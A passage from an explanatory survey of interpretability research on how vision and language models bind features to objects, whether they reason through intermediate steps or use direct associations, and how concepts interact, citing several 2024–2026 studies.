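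The best-fitting formula added the concept vectors to a product taken across both objects, and used separate vectors for the first and second positions. Across about 500 models, those that fitted this formula better also tended to recognise new objects better. This correlation doesn't show that the models carry out this exact multiplication. When fitted to CLIP, the formula recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects.

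### How language models find the right word

Language models face the same problem with sentences. In one example, a model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and has to say what Tim loves. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) traces the idea of binding IDs to Feng and Steinhardt, who proposed that models give words in the same group a shared tag. Later researchers argued that this tag is the group's position in the sequence of groups.

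Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine three ways of retrieving the answer:

- **Positional:** the model works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the drink or food from that group.
- **Lexical:** it looks for the group that contains "Tim" and retrieves what goes with him.
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer that leads directly to the word "tea".

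The reflexive mechanism isn't redundant when the question is who loves tea. These models read from left to right, so the activations at "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later. A search for the group containing "tea" would therefore find no match at "Tim".

All three mechanisms give "tea" as the answer to the original question. To tell them apart, the researchers used an interchange intervention. They ran the model on a source text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They then copied the activations at the last word of the source, just before the model retrieves its answer, into the run on the original text.

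| What the copied activations carry | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | tea |
| Position: the second group | jam |
| The name in the question: Ann | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the researchers had copied the finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, they changed the source so that Ann loves cod, a word missing from the original text. The model didn't answer "cod", which is consistent with a copied pointer that had nothing to point to. When they copied activations from one layer later, after retrieval, it did answer "cod", so the model could give a word from outside the text.

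The balance between the mechanisms changes as the list gets longer. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour in the middle, where the position signal spread over neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive signals stayed sharp there, and the model relied on them more. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

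To test this account, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a causal model that gives each group a score with three parts: a bell curve centred on the copied position, with a width that depends on that position; a bonus for the group the lexical mechanism selects; and a bonus for the group the reflexive mechanism selects. They fitted the weights to a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, then compared predicted and actual probabilities after new interventions. The combined model scored 0.95 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. A model using position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

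An auditor who had tested only two or three groups could have concluded that the model binds by position, an explanation that would have failed on longer lists. When 10,000 tokens of filler text were added, the position signal almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism also weakened. The researchers suggest this may explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

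An auditor can also probe for the binding in the wrong place. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes a test with two entities, each with its own colours. At the word for one entity, a probe could read the other entity's colours almost as well as that entity's own, and the small difference vanished after about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model retrieves the binding from the original text when a question requires it. An auditor who probed only that word could wrongly conclude that the model had lost track of which colours belonged to which entity.

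A model also has to update its bindings when the facts change, such as when an object moves from one box to another. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a small group of attention heads that carries the updated binding in Gemma and Llama models. In Gemma, the updated binding appeared in both the queries, which determine what a head looks for, and the keys, which determine what it can find. In Llama, it was mainly in the keys, so a test designed for one family could miss part of the mechanism in the other.

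### Position as an index in images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, use location in a similar way. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) gave Qwen2-VL an image and a caption describing every object but one. Just before the model described the remaining object, its middle layers represented the object's location, and later layers represented its colour and shape. Some attention heads computed the location, and others used it to retrieve the colour and shape.

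The researchers tested this by swapping the location information of two objects in the keys of their image patches, leaving everything else in place. The model then gave the colour of one object when asked for the colour of the other. The swap was 93% to 99% effective in the layers where they had found the retrieval heads, and far less effective in earlier layers.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* traces most of this location information to the vision encoder, the part of the model that first processes the image. In five models, swapping the patches that contained two objects reliably changed the answer only when the researchers also swapped the surrounding strips of background. When they removed the encoder's information about order, the language part of the model produced a weaker version of its own.

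Binding errors become more common when objects share features. In Assouel and colleagues' test, accuracy on a grid of 16 objects was 79% when the objects differed clearly and 59% when they were combinations of the same few colours and shapes. The location signal was also weaker when the objects shared features. Replacing it with the average signal from images of clearly different objects raised accuracy to 70%, recovering about half of the lost accuracy. Weak location information therefore caused a good part of the errors, but not all of them.

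Strengthening the signal also helps on ordinary photographs. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* reports that amplifying the directions found by its position probes corrected 40% of a Gemma model's errors about where objects were and 54% of a Qwen model's. Amplifying random directions corrected 10% and 13%. The researchers chose the strength separately for each image, which favours the method, but improvements remained when they chose it using other data.

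CLIP and Qwen2-VL can make the same mistake for different reasons. CLIP's embeddings contain binding information that its matching score doesn't use. Qwen2-VL uses location to bind features, but this mechanism becomes unreliable when a scene contains many similar objects. A probe for the square's colour could succeed on both models, and an interchange intervention on a simple scene would show Qwen2-VL binding correctly. To find where the mechanism breaks down, an auditor has to repeat the intervention with more objects and more shared features.

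### How often current models misbind

Figures from August 2026 show that the problem persists in commercial models. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) showed seven models photographs containing three to six objects of the same kind and asked 9,580 questions, such as what colour the leftmost car was. They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it was true of another object of that kind in the photograph.

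| Model | Accuracy | Questions answered with another object's property or position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 81.5% | 9.3% |
| Five open models | 54.4% to 76.7% | 13.7% to 34.0% |

The model with the highest accuracy did not have the lowest rate of misbinding, so overall accuracy doesn't measure binding well. The misbinding count may also include other errors, because a model that miscounts from the left and correctly reads the colour of the wrong car would get the same score as one that finds the right car but reports a neighbour's colour. The study included no models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

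In both groups of models, about 80% of these errors came from an adjacent object, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbouring objects interfere with each other. The figure is less striking because almost three quarters of the groups had only three objects, and a wrong object chosen at random from a group of three is a neighbour two thirds of the time.

People also mix up which property belongs to which object. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) describes the psychologist Anne Treisman's theory that the brain binds features by attending to one location at a time. Without that attention, people can see illusory conjunctions, such as a blue circle and a red square where there was a red circle and a blue square.

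Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested whether the same remedy works for models. They first found that Qwen2.5-VL represents objects mostly through reusable colour and shape components. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mainly to objects that shared the T's colour or shape, such as a green L. A separate code for each combination of colour and shape would avoid this interference, but the model would have to learn every combination individually.

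One version of the model was trained to answer directly and another to list each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. Both were almost perfect at finding a single target among 50 objects. With more targets, which should have made the search easier, only the version that listed the objects kept working. For a counting task, both versions were trained on scenes with up to ten objects. On scenes with 11 to 15, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero. It had apparently learned regularities in the training scenes instead of how to search or count. Listing objects worked much better, but it required specially generated training examples for each task.

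### Correct answers without a binding mechanism

Whether a model learns to bind may depend more on its training data than on its design. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models on sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. The model is given one complete example and the first two items of a new sequence, and must supply the third. To do this in general, it has to represent which item fills role A and which fills role B.

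In some training sets, each item could appear in either role. In others, half the items appeared only as A and half only as B, so a model could succeed by memorising each item's role. Both kinds of training produced nearly perfect accuracy on new sequences of the same type. The researchers then replaced the average activation for one role with that for the other, which should make a model that represents roles switch to the opposite pattern. Models trained with flexible roles switched in 98% of cases, while those trained with fixed roles almost never did.

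When the researchers reversed the fixed roles, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 items failed, while those with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. More varied data also encouraged a binding mechanism in a second task, which required models to link entities to attributes. Network design made little difference, and even simple networks without attention showed signs of the mechanism.

Accuracy also didn't show when the mechanism appeared. With small vocabularies and flexible roles, models reached 95% accuracy while the intervention still had little or no effect. Its effect rose sharply much later in training.

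## Intermediate steps: whether a language model follows the expected chain

A model that binds correctly can find which drink belongs to which person, but many questions need two facts in a row, with the first supplying the subject of the second. "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" combines the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Texas is the bridge, an intermediate result that the question doesn't mention. A model can write out such steps before answering, but if it has to answer at once, any steps must take place in its activations.

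The expected rule applies two functions in turn, capital(state(Dallas)). A direct association between Dallas and Austin, learned from texts that mention both, gives the same answer. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an accuracy score can't be used to distinguish memorised knowledge from reasoning. Four findings provide evidence about which route a model takes.

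| Finding | In the Dallas example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is readable | A detector finds "Texas" in the activations | The answer may not depend on it |
| The bridge comes before the answer | "Texas" is readable in an earlier layer than "Austin" | Both may come straight from "Dallas" |
| Changing the bridge changes the answer as the rule predicts | Replacing "Texas" with "California" produces "Sacramento" | A direct route may also contribute |
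| No direct route does the work | The model succeeds even where it can't have learned a direct association | Other questions may work differently |

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a replacement model, in which 30 million sparsely active features stand in for the original's neurons. For this one prompt, they drew a graph of which features activated which others, removed the weak links and grouped features with related meanings. One path led from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin".

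The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time, pushing it past zero to a negative multiple of its usual value. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model therefore handled the state and the request for a capital separately, as the two-step rule requires.

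To swap Texas for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had not injected the features for saying "Sacramento", so the later layers had to get from the state to its capital.

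This is strong evidence that the bridge can control the answer, but weaker evidence of how much the model relies on it in normal use, because the researchers chose the strength of the intervention. Swapping in places other than US states sometimes required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. They conclude that two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut in the Dallas case.

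### Puzzles that never name the country

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tests the bridge on many more questions, using Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. A typical prompt is "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the model should continue with "Ottawa". The prompt doesn't mention Canada or indicate that countries matter. The questions cover more than 40 countries. The starting point is a city, a university or a landmark, and the answer is either a capital or a telephone calling code.

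Because the puzzles had two kinds of answer, the researchers could run a sharper interchange intervention. They copied activations from a puzzle that led from a university to its country's calling code into one that led from a city to a capital. If the source puzzle ends with a Swiss university, for example, the model should favour Switzerland's calling code when the copied activations hold the finished answer, but Bern, which is not the answer to either puzzle, when they hold the country.

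One pair of attention heads in layer 24 had an especially strong effect. When the researchers copied the output of these two heads, the capital of the source puzzle's country ranked in the model's top ten answers at least 73% of the time and ranked first more than 40% of the time. Without the intervention, that capital usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. The heads' output was also similar for puzzles with the same country, even when the starting clue or the type of answer differed. Other heads, deeper in the model, turned the country into the specific answer.

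The model relied on these heads more, and answered more accurately, when the prompt contained more examples. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had a weaker and noisier form of the same mechanism and was much less accurate. An auditor can't assume that two models from one family reach an answer through the same steps.

The swapped capital didn't always rank first. Other heads might still have carried the original country, or a direct association might have supported the original capital. The swapped capital's rank doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

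### Direct associations

Suppose someone asks a model which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The chain goes through 1984 to the United States, but a model that merely associates Johansson with the United States would give the same answer.

Asking a model about each step separately can expose some shortcuts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a model answers the whole question correctly but gets one of its steps wrong. It also cites work from 2024 in which models still answered some multi-step questions after researchers removed their knowledge of the first step.

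In 2025, Yang and colleagues instead excluded questions that models could answer through direct associations. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three. The drop may overstate how often models depend on shortcuts, since excluding familiar pairings could also remove the people and places that models know best. Yang's group also found the bridge in the activations when models reasoned through the steps, but not on questions prone to shortcuts. In this case, detecting a concept did help to identify whether a model had followed the steps or used a shortcut.

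A direct association can cause errors when a fact changes. If Texas moved its capital to Houston and an engineer updated only that fact in the model, the chain from Dallas through Texas would lead to Houston, but the direct association from Dallas would still lead to Austin. According to Pan and colleagues, a 2024 study by Ju and colleagues traced failures of this kind to neurons that link the first item in a chain directly to the last.

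Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o, on synthetic facts and then asked questions that required combining two facts. For example, a model might learn that an invented person lives in Texas and then be asked for the capital of that person's state. No text links the person to Austin, so the model has to combine the synthetic fact with the real one that Austin is the capital of Texas. The models could answer such questions, but they failed when both facts were synthetic.

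This failure is the simplest case of the problem with auditing isolated concepts, because having both facts was not enough to connect them. Liu and colleagues found the same gap with real facts. They used MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-step questions, and recorded whether each model could answer each step separately. The table includes only questions for which the model could answer every step.

| Number of steps | GPT-J, whole question correct | Llama 3, whole question correct |
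|---|---|---|
| Two | 44% | 59% |
| Three | 27% | 41% |
| Four | 19% | 41% |

Both models are small by current standards, with 6 and 8 billion parameters. Even so, an auditor who confirmed that Llama 3 could recall every fact in a four-step chain, and predicted from this that it could answer the question, would have been wrong more than half the time.

### Training a model to skip the steps

Some models have designated places for reasoning steps that they don't write out. COCONUT (Hao et al., 2024) trains a model to feed its final-layer activations back into itself as "latent tokens" instead of writing its reasoning in words. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2025) tested whether a model trained this way would use the latent tokens for reasoning.

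Researchers trained Llama 3 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. In one version of the training data, they preceded each question with a passage that contained plenty of information related to the right answer but did not state it. A model could then learn to give whatever answer the passage suggested.

| Passage before the test question | Accuracy after training with planted passages | Accuracy after ordinary training |
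|---|---|---|
| Points to the right answer | nearly 100% | slightly above 60% |
| None | 13% | slightly above 60% |
| Points to a wrong answer | nearly 0% | slightly above 60% |

Training had replaced the chain with a different rule. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary data, where such reliable cues are rare.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that latent tokens encourage shortcuts. After one pass through the training data, when the model still wrote its steps in words, 20% of its answers on the misleading questions followed the planted passage. After the second pass, when latent tokens had begun to replace the written steps, nearly 100% did. But by then the model had also had twice as much training on the shortcut, which could explain part or all of the rise.

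Another experiment supports their claim that the latent tokens do little. The researchers swapped the tokens between unrelated questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Llama 3's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%, and 17.9% of its answers changed. Swapping written steps lowered accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4% and changed 52.8% of answers. The pattern was similar in three other models. However, MMLU isn't the best test for hidden steps, because many of its questions mainly test knowledge. Pan and colleagues note that even written reasoning often adds little on MMLU.

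### Whether layer order is step order

A model's layers run in a fixed order, so it is natural to read them as a timeline. If "Texas" becomes readable in layer 10 and "Austin" in layer 20, the model seems to have computed the state before the capital.

Biran and colleagues found support for this reading in 2024. According to Pan and colleagues, early layers identified the bridge and later layers used it to complete the answer. Many failures occurred because the bridge appeared too late. By the time the model has worked out "Texas", it may already have passed the layers that could retrieve the capital. To test this, Biran's group copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one so the model could use those layers again. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that this corrected up to 66% of wrong answers.

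Liu and colleagues challenge the timeline. They analysed questions that a model had answered correctly both as a whole and step by step. They inserted each activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it, then checked whether the description named the bridge or the answer. The activations came from every layer, at the last word of the question's subject (such as "Dallas") and at the last word of the whole question.

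In Llama 3, the final answer became readable before the first bridge in 37.2% of two-step cases, 46.0% of three-step cases and 69.8% of four-step cases. Averages can hide this reversed order. On two-step questions, the first bridge appeared at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1, as the timeline predicts. On four-step questions, the average order was reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at layer 5.6.

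In Liu and colleagues' alternative account, the early layers recall many related facts at once, at several words in the question, and later attention layers select the answer from these facts. At the end of the Dallas question, the words "capital", "state" and "Dallas" could bring up "Austin" before the model had fully worked out "Texas". Liu and colleagues call this an intuition-like signal. A signal at the last word can influence the final choice, though not the processing of earlier words.

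The inversion is a good reason not to infer a chain from layer order alone, but it doesn't show that the chain is absent. The percentages cover only the questions for which both the bridge and the answer were readable, 258 of the 609 two-step questions the model answered correctly. Readings from early layers are also noisy, since a mostly random description may still name a well-known city or country. When the researchers filtered out the least relevant 90% of descriptions, the average gap on four-step questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. In GPT-J, the first bridge appeared before the final answer on average for every length of question.

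The early answer is also hard to connect to the model's output. Liu and colleagues corrupted activations one place at a time and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the last words did more damage than corrupting them at the subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3, it did much less damage, even though this was the model in which the answer most clearly came first. Llama 3 may encode "Austin" early and still depend mainly on what it computes from "Dallas".

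### Sums that need an order

Arithmetic makes it easier to separate the parts from the rule for combining them. The expressions (3 + 4) × 2 and 3 + (4 × 2) contain the same numbers and operations, but the first equals 14 and the second equals 11. An audit that found these numbers and operations in a model's activations would give the same report for both.

Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues in which models that had to calculate without written steps treated operations as commutative, ignoring the order of the numbers even when it mattered. For example, if *a* = 9 − 4, then *a* − 2 is 3 but 2 − *a* is −3. A model that just takes the difference between 5 and 2 gets 3 for both. This shortcut works if every training problem follows the same template.

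When Lin's group shuffled the order of the statements in each problem, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, the models' performance collapsed. A model that ignored order would have been unaffected, so these models must have depended on where the numbers appeared in the template and did not follow how one statement fed into the next.

A correct answer to a hard sum makes some intermediate calculation likely, but it doesn't identify which one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* uses the example (3 + 4) × 2 to argue that a model that answers correctly must calculate the intermediate results, since the natural method first finds seven. But a model could also compute 3 × 2 and 4 × 2 and add them, which gives 14 without producing a seven.

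### Hidden steps in larger models

Brauer and colleagues looked for intermediate results in two much larger open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80). They placed filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The dots add no information, but they give the model more positions to compute at. With the filler, Kimi K2's accuracy on this task rose from 27% to 36%. On a chain of equations with made-up values, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

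To see what the models computed at the dots, the researchers applied each model's output step to activations from earlier layers, which shows what word or number the model would produce from them. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts correctly, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it got the sum wrong, both numbers still appeared, but the correct sum did not.

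The missing sum is partly unavoidable, because the correct sum is the answer and the model gave a different one. The result matters for an audit because both numbers were present even when the model failed to combine them.

Interventions showed that the model uses what it stores at the dots. In one task, it had to add a given number to a single fact, such as Mozart's age at death. The researchers paired questions with the same given number but different facts, then copied the stored information at 100 dots from one question to the other. The answer that the copied fact would produce rose from a typical rank of 96 to 11. It became the model's answer in 13% of cases, so the original question usually still had enough influence to prevent a complete switch.

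The same readings support the timeline more strongly than Liu and colleagues' results do. On the equations without filler, the intermediate values appeared in earlier layers than the answer did. The model had to compute every value from the prompt, so it couldn't have recalled these answers from training. Layer order may therefore be a better guide to how a model calculates than to how it recalls familiar facts, where association can bring up the answer early.

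Newer commercial models can also answer unusual chains without writing out the intermediate steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026), Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step and 34% of three-step questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%. Brauer and colleagues note that Gemini's three-step figure was 18% without filler. Few texts are likely to link Tesla's age to an element, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of this success. But the accuracy figures don't show what happened inside the models, and neither company publishes the weights an outside researcher would need to check.

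### Two routes at once

Evidence of a chain and evidence of a shortcut would conflict only if a model had to choose one. Lindsey and colleagues found both in the Dallas example, and Liu and colleagues write the combination as a sum. Leaving out less important routes, the probability of the right answer is roughly

P(stepwise route) × P(each step succeeds) + P(direct route) × P(direct recall succeeds).

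Suppose the stepwise route has a weight of 0.6 and each of its two steps succeeds with probability 0.9, while the direct route has a weight of 0.4 and succeeds with probability 0.5. The stepwise route then contributes 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 to "Austin", and the direct route 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A real network combines its routes in a more complicated way, but the example shows how two reasonable tests can lead to opposite conclusions.

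If an auditor replaces "Texas" with "California", the 0.486 moves to "Sacramento" and "Austin" keeps 0.2. The model answers "Sacramento", as it would without a direct route. If the auditor instead deletes "Texas", "Austin" may remain the most likely answer at 0.2 because no other city has much support, which would make the bridge seem unnecessary.

Under the two-route account, a successful swap doesn't rule out a shortcut, and a correct answer without the bridge doesn't show that the model never uses the chain. But the account can fit almost any result unless researchers predict how much each route should contribute. To test it, they would have to report the probabilities of both the original answer and the one the swap implies, and compare familiar questions with ones that have no direct association. If the account is right, the original answer should keep more of its probability on the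 familiar questions.

How often a model follows the chain can also change during training. In their survey, Pan and colleagues describe 2024 experiments by Wang and colleagues in which small transformers first memorised answers to two-step questions and only much later developed a mechanism that combined the separate facts. The change came sooner when the training data had a higher ratio of combined facts to single ones. According to later work cited in the survey, ordinary text often has too few of these connections to trigger the change, although adding synthetic examples can help. A model might therefore follow the chain in subjects where its training data spelled out many such connections, and rely on direct associations elsewhere.

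## Interaction: when the joint effect of concepts differs from the sum

If a model can reach the answer "Austin" by two routes, it can keep that answer when an auditor removes only one of them. Testing each route separately would suggest that neither matters, even though the model would lose the answer if both were removed. Separate tests mislead whenever the joint effect of two concepts differs from the sum of their individual effects.

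Let f(AB) be the model's output when concepts A and B are both in its internal state, f(A) and f(B) the outputs when only one of them is, and f(neither) the output when both are missing. The concepts are additive if each changes the output by the same amount whether or not the other is present. The interaction term measures the departure from additivity:

f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The interaction equals the effect of adding A when B is present, f(AB) − f(B), minus the effect of adding A when B is absent, f(A) − f(neither). It also equals the drop in output from removing A, plus the drop from removing B, minus the drop from removing both. The table applies this to an input where both concepts are present and the output is 1.

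| Rule | Drop after removing A | Drop after removing B | Drop after removing both | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.5 for each concept | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Both or neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the answer needs both concepts, removing either one eliminates it, so the two separate drops add up to twice the joint effect. If either concept is enough, removing one changes nothing, so testing them one at a time makes both seem irrelevant. A model that gives the answer when both concepts are present or both are absent produces the same single-removal results as a model that needs both. The auditor can tell them apart only by removing both concepts together.

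### Removing and restoring

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes that are each sufficient. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interventions on one component at a time systematically miss such causes. Networks can easily implement this kind of overdetermination. ReLU, a standard network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero, so if *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1, the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*) computes "*x* or *y*". *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a tiny transformer with an OR gate like this. The paper's search algorithm found only one of the gate's two inputs.

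An auditor can also start from a corrupted input and restore one component at a time. Restoring A alone brings back the answer under "A or B" but not under "A and B". In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine the removal and restoration tests to classify the connections in a language model. They label a connection "and" if only removal has an effect; "or" if only restoration does; and additive if both do. They found that "or" connections typically link backup paths for the same function, while "and" connections often link paths with different functions that are all necessary. The labels depend on how large a change counts as an effect. If the thresholds for the two tests don't match, the method mislabels some additive connections as "and" or "or".

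For two concepts, removal and restoration together give all four outputs in the interaction term. They can still miss an interaction among three. In the network that follows the majority of its three "striped" sites, for example, neither removing one site alone nor restoring one site alone changes the output.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that redundancy is found throughout biological and artificial neural networks, but argues that this doesn't undermine interventions in principle, since anyone who studies causes by intervening has to deal with overlapping causes and design suitable controls. This is a fair defence of interventions, but it doesn't justify testing concepts only one at a time.

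Mueller also points out that causal dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards him, and he survives because he ducks, but he doesn't survive because of the boulder. Likewise, a component of a network can help build an intermediate concept without measurably affecting the final answer.

In a study of how a small language model continues numbered lists, researchers kept only features that affected the model's output, and the feature for "next item in a sequence" seemed to have no inputs. Mueller instead measured effects on that feature and found a chain leading to it. Features for individual numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. An auditor who wants to know how a model builds a concept therefore has to measure effects on the concept as well as on the output.

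### Minimal sets of concepts

The most direct way to find concepts that act together is to test sets of them. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for two kinds of set in image classifiers. A sufficient set preserves the model's answer when the researchers erase other concepts on their list. Erasing a contrastive set changes the answer. Both kinds must be minimal, meaning no smaller subset has the same effect.

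On an image with both concepts, the rule "A and B" has one minimal sufficient set, {A, B}, and two minimal contrastive sets, {A} and {B}. The rule "A or B" has two minimal sufficient sets, {A} and {B}, and one minimal contrastive set, {A, B}. These sets distinguish the two rules even though their importance scores are identical.

The computation needed to test every set of concepts grows exponentially, because *n* concepts form 2ⁿ sets. Canizales and colleagues used lists of 150 to 300 concepts, and 300 concepts form about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sets. Even checking whether one set is sufficient takes a lot of computation, because the answer must stay the same for every combination of the remaining concepts.

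To reduce the computation this check takes, the researchers assume that putting a concept back never moves the model away from its original answer. They can then erase all the remaining concepts at once and run the last part of the model only once. They report evidence that this assumption suits their models, but it fails for "both or neither", where erasing both concepts leaves the answer unchanged. The shortcut would therefore classify both concepts as unnecessary.

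The search was still difficult with this shortcut. The researchers limited one algorithm to sets of at most two concepts and another to 250 rounds, and they stopped every run after ten hours. They often found hundreds or thousands of sets for a single image. For satellite images of lakes that one network mistook for pasture, one version of the method found more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image on average.

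If the assumption holds, a complete list of sufficient sets gives the rule for that image, because the model keeps its answer whenever at least one set is intact. But a rule with 10,000 alternatives is too long for anyone to understand, so Canizales and colleagues look for sets that recur across many images, which tend to be short. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" was enough on its own. An auditor can learn from this, even without the full rule, that the model can recognise a ship from its surroundings.

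### How well single effects predict joint ones

Testing every set is unnecessary if a simple formula predicts most of the results. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, investigated this in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

1. For each prompt, they took the 16 sparse autoencoder features that were most active at one layer and position.
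2. They removed a random subset of these features from the activations and left everything else unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct.
3. They ran the remaining layers and recorded a behaviour, such as how strongly the model preferred the correct form of a verb.
4. They repeated this for 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, fitted formulas to 256 of the results, and tested the formulas on the other 128.

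The simplest formula adds one number for each feature that remains. A second formula also includes a number for each of the 120 pairs of features. The main measure, the additivity residual, is the share of the variation in behaviour that the best formula of the first kind can't explain. It is one third for both "A and B" and "A or B", but the pair's number has opposite signs in the two cases.

In the layers Ma and colleagues studied most closely, the typical residual was only 1.5% to 8.2% across 18 combinations of model and task. Single effects also predicted the ranking of the untested subsets with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and adding pairs raised this to 0.996.

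Part of this success is due to the features themselves. Replacing the 16 features with random mixtures of them raised the residual in all 18 cases, including from 2.2% to 12.0% for one model's choice of verb form. This is good evidence for studying features individually, since their separate effects are often a reliable guide to their joint effect.

A small residual (the difference between the concepts' joint effect and the sum of their separate effects) isn't evidence that the model's whole rule is additive, because earlier layers may already have combined the concepts. If a model has a feature for "red square", that feature can have a purely additive effect on later layers even though the model needed an interaction to compute it. In the earliest layers tested, residuals were much larger, at 11% to 32%. They usually shrank in later layers, partly because features had less remaining computation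 in which to interact. Smaller interventions also look more additive, and removing only half of each feature's contribution lowered the residual in eight of nine cases.

Single effects predicted joint effects much less well when Ma and colleagues steered a model with features instead of removing them. They added combinations of 16 published steering features to Llama 3.1 and measured its accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Single effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779. Mueller and colleagues found nearly additive effects when they steered two features together, but these results suggest that this may not extend to larger groups.

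### When the active features change

These formulas apply to one prompt at a time, with a fixed set of active features. A different combination of concepts may activate different features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* with phrases such as "yellow shovel". If features simply accumulate, adding "yellow" should activate features for the colour without switching off any for the shovel.

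The researchers built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives, and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features active for the noun alone, and more adjectives switched off more features. But in simulated activations built from known features, sufficiently wide autoencoders kept nearly all the expected features. The method can therefore work when activations are sums of separate concepts.

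Even a slight drop in activation can switch off a weak feature by pushing it below its threshold. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. Around 80% of these were close to the threshold at the noun when they disappeared, and few were strongly suppressed, so the model may still have had much of the information. Bolik and colleagues considered two explanations for the losses, interference between overlapping features and the replacement of general features by more specific ones, but neither seemed sufficient. Whatever the cause, an auditor can't assume that features found for "shovel" will also be active for "yellow shovel".

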